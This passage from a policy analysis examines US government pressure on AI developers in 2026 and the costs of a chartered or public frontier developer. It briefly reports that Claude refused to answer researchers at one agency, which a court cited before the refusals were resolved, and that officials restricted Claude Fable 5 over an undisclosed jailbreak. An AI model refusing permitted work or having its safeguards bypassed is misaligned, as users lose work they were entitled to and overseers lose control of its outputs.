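The D.C. Circuit gave the government much more deference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent, only that Claude's training could constrain a military operation, even though Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, however,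 that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had made a similar point about reliability, but concluded that nobody should let Claude kill without supervision, whereas Katsas concluded that the military had reason to distrust the product.

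On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

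For now, an injunction blocks the wider penalties, but the narrower ban on Anthropic in Pentagon contracts remains. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which would go well beyond the two restrictions in the California record.

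Anthropic had warned the California court that the full penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that depended on defence contractors might have had to give in before a judge ruled.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

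In June 2026 the government intervened again, directing a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards, but had given the company no evidence or details. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction.

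Public reports suggest that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had alerted the government. The Cairo Review infers that the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies were probably involved too, and thinks that they, the White House and the companies improvised the decision. It found no clear answer as to who had the authority to make the decision. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released an updated version by 1 September.

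The restriction may well have made people safer. Mythos models are unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and waiting for a full hearing could have given attackers time to use the jailbreak. But the government did not publicly identify the fault or the repair, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction was a sound safety decision or an overreaction. Amazon's role makes this harder to judge, because it could probably see misuse that officials could not, but it also develops models that compete with Anthropic's. There is no evidence that Amazon acted for commercial reasons, but there was also no public procedure that would have revealed such a motive.

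The executive order on 30 days' early access to frontier models, issued at about the same time, was supposed to avoid this kind of control. It rejected licences and compulsory approval and made early access voluntary. However, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and regular consultation. A company that had watched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might hesitate to refuse.

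### Purchasing rules and a voluntary accord

Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is more openly political. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. A developer that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay to remove the model. The White House budget office gave agencies detailed instructions that December.

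The legal power here rests on the government's freedom to choose what it buys. A government has good reason to want accurate and nonpartisan tools, and developers can comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. But the president's appointees decide what counts as neutral, so this is a partisan condition of the kind critics fear. The condition applies only to federal purchases, and agencies may make exceptions for national security systems. A developer could train a separate model for the government, but changing the one everybody uses might be cheaper.

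The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers safety more directly. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from military contracts, so the government officially treated the company as a security risk and as a partner in AI safety in the same week.

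On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, who was already national intelligence director, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Clayton can see classified evidence about foreign threats, which could help him judge a dangerous model. But the intelligence agencies he oversees also want to use frontier models, which is awkward for someone with influence over AI safety.

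### Shares for the government

Senator Sanders's plan is one of three proposals that would give the government a financial interest in AI developers. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving a sovereign wealth fund a 50% stake (Reason's *No One Can Control the Future*). Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* quotes him as wanting voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that the government could block decisions that hurt citizens. Congress would have to pass a law to enact the plan.

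In June, Trump said he would invite 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", which might include shares. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. The Financial Times described the offer as an attempt to defuse political pressure, and Techdirt sees it as payment to avoid Trump's attacks. Later that month, Kalash still described reported discussions rather than an agreement.

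The US government can take a stake in a company without a new law if the company wants something from it. It acquired roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants, many of which it had already promised, into shares. An AI developer that relied on federal help with chips, power or permits could face a similar bargain.

A stake also gives the government a reason to protect the company's share price. Suppose OpenAI is worth $852 billion and a safety regulator blocks a release, reducing that value by 10%. The public fund would lose about $4.3 billion if it held a 5% stake and about $43 billion if it held 50%. Schneier on Security draws a comparison with Norway, arguing that the government's dependence on oil companies has inhibited it from acting on climate change.

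Kalash would put any shares in a separate public fund with few or no votes and keep the fund away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He would also rule out immunity from antitrust law or liability. These safeguards would make it harder for officials to direct a company, but a president could still worry about the fund's losses. Sanders's voting shares would make it easier for officials to direct companies, which he wants and Kalash opposes.

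### What a charter would have changed

| Episode | Power the government used | Probable effect of a charter |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Procurement laws and a presidential order | Would not have prevented it, and might have made it worse |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Could have required reasons, a time limit and an appeal |
| "Woke AI" order | Purchasing | Might have extended the test to models on public sale |
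| Proposed equity stakes | A new tax, or bargaining | More occasions to bargain, unless the law forbade it |
| White House Accord | None, since companies volunteered | Could have made the audits compulsory |

Supporters of charters would expect published rules and appeals to replace improvised pressure. Fable 5 is their best example. A charter law could have named the official allowed to restrict a model, required that official to show the evidence to the company and a judge, and set an end date for the restriction. Some of the evidence would have had to stay secret, but a judge can examine classified material. The accord would also have been stronger as law, because a company can abandon a voluntary audit once it becomes inconvenient.

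The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is less encouraging, because rules already existed. Under section 3252, Hegseth had to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. He announced the designation on social media first, and the Pentagon later conceded that it had made procedural errors. The rules did not stop him from acting, but they gave Anthropic grounds to sue.

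The wording of the rules also mattered. Anthropic won under the law that required an "adversary" and lost under the one that covered "any person". A charter that officials could revoke for any risk to the public interest would be closer to the second law. A safer charter would list specific grounds for revocation, such as releasing a model that had failed a required test.

Formal rules might not replace informal pressure. China requires developers to register their models, yet its officials also steer companies through party channels, state contracts and unpublished guidance, according to the Cairo Review. An American charter would give officials another way to press developers, and would not by itself remove the government's purchasing power or its powers under the Defense Production Act.

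Critics fear that a charter would make government threats more powerful. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, including $2 billion from federal agencies and defence contractors. Without a charter, a president can cost it $2 billion a year by ordering those customers to stop buying. If the president could also threaten its charter, even a 10% chance of losing a year's revenue would mean an expected loss of $5 billion. The developer would then have a stronger reason than Anthropic had to give up a safety restriction.

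Appeals reduce this threat only if the developer can keep operating in the meantime. Lin issued her first injunction 23 days after Hegseth signed the designation. If a revocation had stopped all sales for that long, the developer in the example would have lost about $3.2 billion. Her final ruling came after 177 days, by which time the loss would have been about $24 billion. The developer might not have recovered that money even if it had won in court.

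A charter law could keep a charter in force during an appeal while letting officials quickly suspend a particular model if it posed an immediate danger. Fable 5 is an example of why this emergency power is necessary. Keeping the power separate from decisions about the charter would prevent a dispute over one model from putting the whole company at risk.

The president's power to dismiss regulators makes these limits more important. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might fire the heads of a charter authority for refusing to act against a company that had angered the White House. Jayapal's plan to have Congress vote on renewals for the largest developers offers some protection, because a president alone could not refuse one. But federal inspectors could still order a shutdown between votes.

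The law could also forbid officials from using a charter to punish a company for its public statements or for turning down a government contract. The Pentagon could still buy from another company. But a company would still have to prove why officials acted, and in Anthropic's case two courts disagreed about the officials' motives.

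## Whether a chartered or public developer could stay at the frontier

A charter makes the most dangerous AI systems safer only if chartered developers build them. A careful developer that falls two years behind still protects people from its own models, but a less careful rival decides how the most capable systems are trained and guarded.

A developer that trails by a few months keeps some influence. The leaders can copy its safety methods, and its staff know enough about recent models to test them for the government. But a safeguard that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one, so this influence shrinks as the gap grows.

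### What a public frontier effort would cost

A study for the research organisation Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), estimated how large a training run the US government could manage if it pooled private developers' chips and spent the same share of national output as it once did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US output a year and NASA about 0.8%, shares worth about $122 billion and $244 billion in mid-2025.

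Suppose the government spent $244 billion a year for three years. Berg and Ho assume that 80% of the money would go on hardware, and that each year a dollar would buy 30% more computing power than the year before. At first-year prices, the hardware would be worth

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion.

Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of capacity, using less precise arithmetic that doubles their speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

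Berg and Ho's headline estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. By the same arithmetic, that would cost about $410 billion a year, or 1.3% of US output. Their other method, which projects Nvidia's chip sales and includes chips that companies already own, gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for about $230 billion a year, or 0.75% of output. Leading the field would therefore cost the public very roughly 1% of US output. The cost could be higher, because neither method accounts for a huge government order raising chip prices.

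After the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware put the year's planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, three times the Apollo figure. Not all of it is for AI, and much of the computing power will serve customers instead of training new models. Even so, the administration's 2027 request for the Energy Department's science programmes was only about 1% of that, at $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. FedScoop reports that the request was 13% less than Congress had provided for 2026. The request for the whole department, including nuclear weapons, was $53.91 billion, less than Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

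A government could get further by taking over private computing power than by buying its own. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have, bringing progress forward by about a year. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost any company. He proposed a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. Investors have since paid for far more than he expected most companies to afford, so the case for public money is weaker than it looked in 2024.

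Electricity is one area where a government might be faster than a company. Berg and Ho's project would use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations that large have usually taken about five years to build. But the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority access to gas plants that companies were already planning to open in 2027. The plants might cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

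### Pay and purchasing

The highest salary on the main federal pay scale in 2026 is $197,200. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and a few researchers elsewhere have received offers many times larger.

A public laboratory could afford to match that average. A thousand researchers at $1.5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, less than 1% of the Apollo-scale budget. The difficulty is political, because Congress would have to defend paying public employees almost four times the president's $400,000 salary. Schneier and Sanders's plan to keep pay in line with the civil service would avoid that dispute, but the laboratory would have to do without those researchers.

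Money might not be enough to keep a public developer at the frontier, because it would also need to attract and keep skilled staff. A 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator hoped that a public AI programme could attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood responds in *A critique of the call for public AI* that he thinks no such staff exist in AI. He expects people the government trains to leave unless it also offers a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. This is one person's opinion, but Lockwood has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry.

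He also mentions that a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Energy Department, so most of the lab's staff are not civil servants. A public AI laboratory could avoid the federal pay scale the same way, but supervising the contractor would then raise the problems it did at the nuclear weapons plants.

Slow purchasing would also handicap a public developer. According to Berg and Ho, xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive. The Energy Department ordered its Frontier supercomputer in 2019, and the machine first topped the world speed rankings in 2022. The comparison is a little unfair because Frontier was a new design, whereas xAI bought chips that Nvidia was already making. Congress could speed up purchasing by letting a public developer skip competitive bidding. But bidding rules also stop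 officials from steering contracts to their friends, so skipping them would leave the developer more exposed to the favouritism that critics of political control expect.

### Apertus

Switzerland has shown what a public developer can do with a small budget. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. They trained the largest version on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The main training run took about six million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour).

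| Model | Training computing power (FLOP) | Compared with Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| Grok 3, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 60 times |
| Berg and Ho's national project, 2027 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 30,000 times |

Apertus therefore used about a third as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. The Swiss supercomputer, Alps, ranks among the ten most powerful in the world and has 10,752 AI chips. Berg and Ho's project would need about 2,500 times as many.

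The programme behind Apertus began with more than ten million GPU hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* reports a further 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028. A critic quoted in SwissCommunity's *Apertus* complained that the model had cost ten million francs, but that is very little by industry standards.

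Apertus's results are in line with its budget. The table shows its scores, in per cent, alongside those of two models of about the same size that Meta and Alibaba released in 2024.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Mathematics (Hendrycks MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
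| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute part of the gap in mathematics and programming to an extra stage of training that most of the other models had received but Apertus had not. Apertus did better with languages. Before its training as a chatbot, it scored higher than any other model they tested on XCOPA, a test of common-sense reasoning in several languages.

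Part of the gap also came from the Swiss team's choice to leave out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including text that others had collected before the owners objected. A public developer may have to follow the law this carefully, and less careful competitors will have more data.

In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss firm Artificialy estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. His firm uses Apertus and praises its translations, so he has no obvious reason to understate its abilities.

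An updated version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried it in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* (2026) reports that the share of answers meeting its stricter quality measure rose from 40% to 59%. Over the same period, Liip's commercial system moved to a newer OpenAI model and rose from 70% to 87%, so the gap narrowed only slightly in a year. Liip had only a few hundred answers from each of the new models, and answer quality also depends on the software that finds the relevant documents.

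Apertus did not aim to reach the frontier, so falling short of it does not count as failure. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, told CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". According to Schneier on Security, Apertus does not seriously compete on performance but is valuable as a public baseline that private companies have to beat on openness and legality as well.

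That openness is a safety advantage, because outsiders can inspect the training data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. But publishing a model that could find software vulnerabilities as well as Anthropic's Mythos does would give everyone that ability, and nobody could recall the model afterward. A public developer with a model that powerful would probably have to keep much of it secret.

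### The Genesis Mission

The largest American public programme, the Genesis Mission, aims to advance science and engineering, not to build AGI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", as quoted in IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. The Energy Department leads the mission and is preparing data to train specialised scientific models. The mission's director, Darío Gil, describes it in Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy’s top research priorities* (2025) as a shared computing platform and a set of challenges in energy, national security and basic science.

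In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for the programme, with contributions from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of that appears to be the Energy Department's first round of awards, which Skinner (2026) puts at up to $5 billion for 278 projects, or at most $18 million each on average. Spreading money widely makes sense for science and pleases more members of Congress, but building a frontier model requires concentrating it.

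Some of the money may not be new. Lockwood lists funding that predates the programme and argues that the department is relabelling existing budgets. The proposed cut to the department's science programmes fits his criticism, because it would make it harder for Genesis to add to what the laboratories already do.

Genesis also relies on the companies it might otherwise compete with. Its private partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to their AI models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department is also building new supercomputers with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. These partnerships get public scientists good tools quickly and cheaply, but they do not give the government its own developer, and they add to the dependence that can make regulators lenient.

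### How quickly followers catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how far behind a well-run follower would be. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Martin Jaggi, another Apertus leader, told the software company ti&m that the gap was a few months, and that models with public training data were a few months further back. If Magnolfi is right, Apertus was much further behind than that, so a follower still needs a large budget.

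A short lag is encouraging for a public laboratory, but the lag is short partly because followers can read the leaders' research, train on their models' answers and skip the experiments that failed. A developer at the front doesn't have these advantages. The estimate also compares only released models, so it misses any stronger ones that companies are keeping for their own use.

The same figure shows that even short delays could erase a chartered developer's lead. If it builds a new generation of models every six months and inspections add a month to each, it will have lost three months after three generations. That equals the average lead over open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

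Inspections make a developer lose its technical lead only if they delay work on the next generation of models. If they delay only public release, the developer loses some revenue but keeps its lead. Unfortunately, the inspections of training and internal tests that might have prevented the breaches of 2026 could also make a developer lose its lead.

### Bell Labs

Bell Labs is the best historical evidence that a regulated company need not fall behind. AT&T, which had a near-monopoly of American telephone service, set it up in 1925. AT&T's local telephone companies paid it a share of their revenue, which partly funded research, and regulators generally let them recover the cost from customers. Bell Labs produced the transistor in 1947, information theory in 1948, a practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and the Unix operating system from 1969. Its scientists could spend years on research with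 no immediate use.

AT&T could pay for this because its customers could not buy telephone service from anyone else, at home or abroad. But AI customers can switch suppliers in minutes or download a foreign model for free. Lockwood makes this objection to treating AI as a utility, arguing that public utilities are tied to the places they serve while AI developers compete worldwide.

The sums are also much larger than any telephone company ever charged its customers for research. Collecting $244 billion a year from roughly 130 million American households would add more than $150 to each household's monthly bills, though in practice businesses would pay a large part of that.

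AT&T also faced little pressure to move quickly. Bell Labs engineers described a cellular telephone network in 1947, but the first commercial one in the United States did not open until 1983, partly because the federal regulator took years to assign radio frequencies. Japan and the Nordic countries opened theirs earlier, but AT&T lost few American callers as a result, and the delay put nobody in danger. If a chartered AI developer were that slow, a foreign rival could take its customers and perhaps gain a military advantage.

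AT&T's Bell Labs started the semiconductor industry but did not keep its lead. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, two much smaller companies, developed the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. A 1956 antitrust settlement had made AT&T license its existing patents to American firms, mostly for free, and had largely confined it to regulated communications. The settlement helped other companies build on Bell Labs' inventions, which was good for the country, but it gave AT&T less reason to lead in semiconductors. Jayapal's framework would similarly limit the businesses that a chartered AI company could enter, and AI today is much closer to the semiconductor industry of the 1950s than to the telephone network.

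### Every firm, one firm or a public rival

Chartering every firm does the least harm to a country's position at the frontier. The companies keep their investors, their pay levels and their freedom to buy quickly. Because the rules bind every company, they don't put any of them behind a domestic rival. Any delay the rules cause helps only foreign developers. Lockwood asks what would stop AI work from moving to a country without such rules.

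Belfield has a partial answer to the problem of companies moving abroad to avoid a charter. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments could restrict sales to developers that accept oversight and to countries with similar regulation. A company that moved to a country without such regulation would then lose its supply. This would work less well if China made enough good chips of its own, or if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

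A protected monopoly would probably start with a bigger lead, because it would have the pooled chips, the best staff from several companies and no domestic rival bidding up the price of either. But the gain from pooling comes only once, and after that the monopoly would have to grow as fast as foreign developers. It would have captive customers at home, as AT&T did, and less pressure to improve. Officials might also struggle to tell whether it was being careful or just slow. If it stalled, the country would have no second developer to turn to.

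A public laboratory operating alongside private rivals would have to buy its own chips and compete for staff, so it is the least likely of the three to lead. Its failure would also do the least damage, because the private companies would still be competing with foreign ones.

But staying a short distance behind costs much less than leading. Berg and Ho calculate that one year of the Energy Department's requested science budget would buy enough computing power for a training run of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the size of the largest they knew of in mid-2025. That budget is about 0.02% of US output, while leading would cost roughly 1%. A laboratory with that budget could check companies' safety claims on its own models and train inspectors who understood the technology. It would have no say in how OpenAI or xAI built their next models unless Congress gave its findings legal force.
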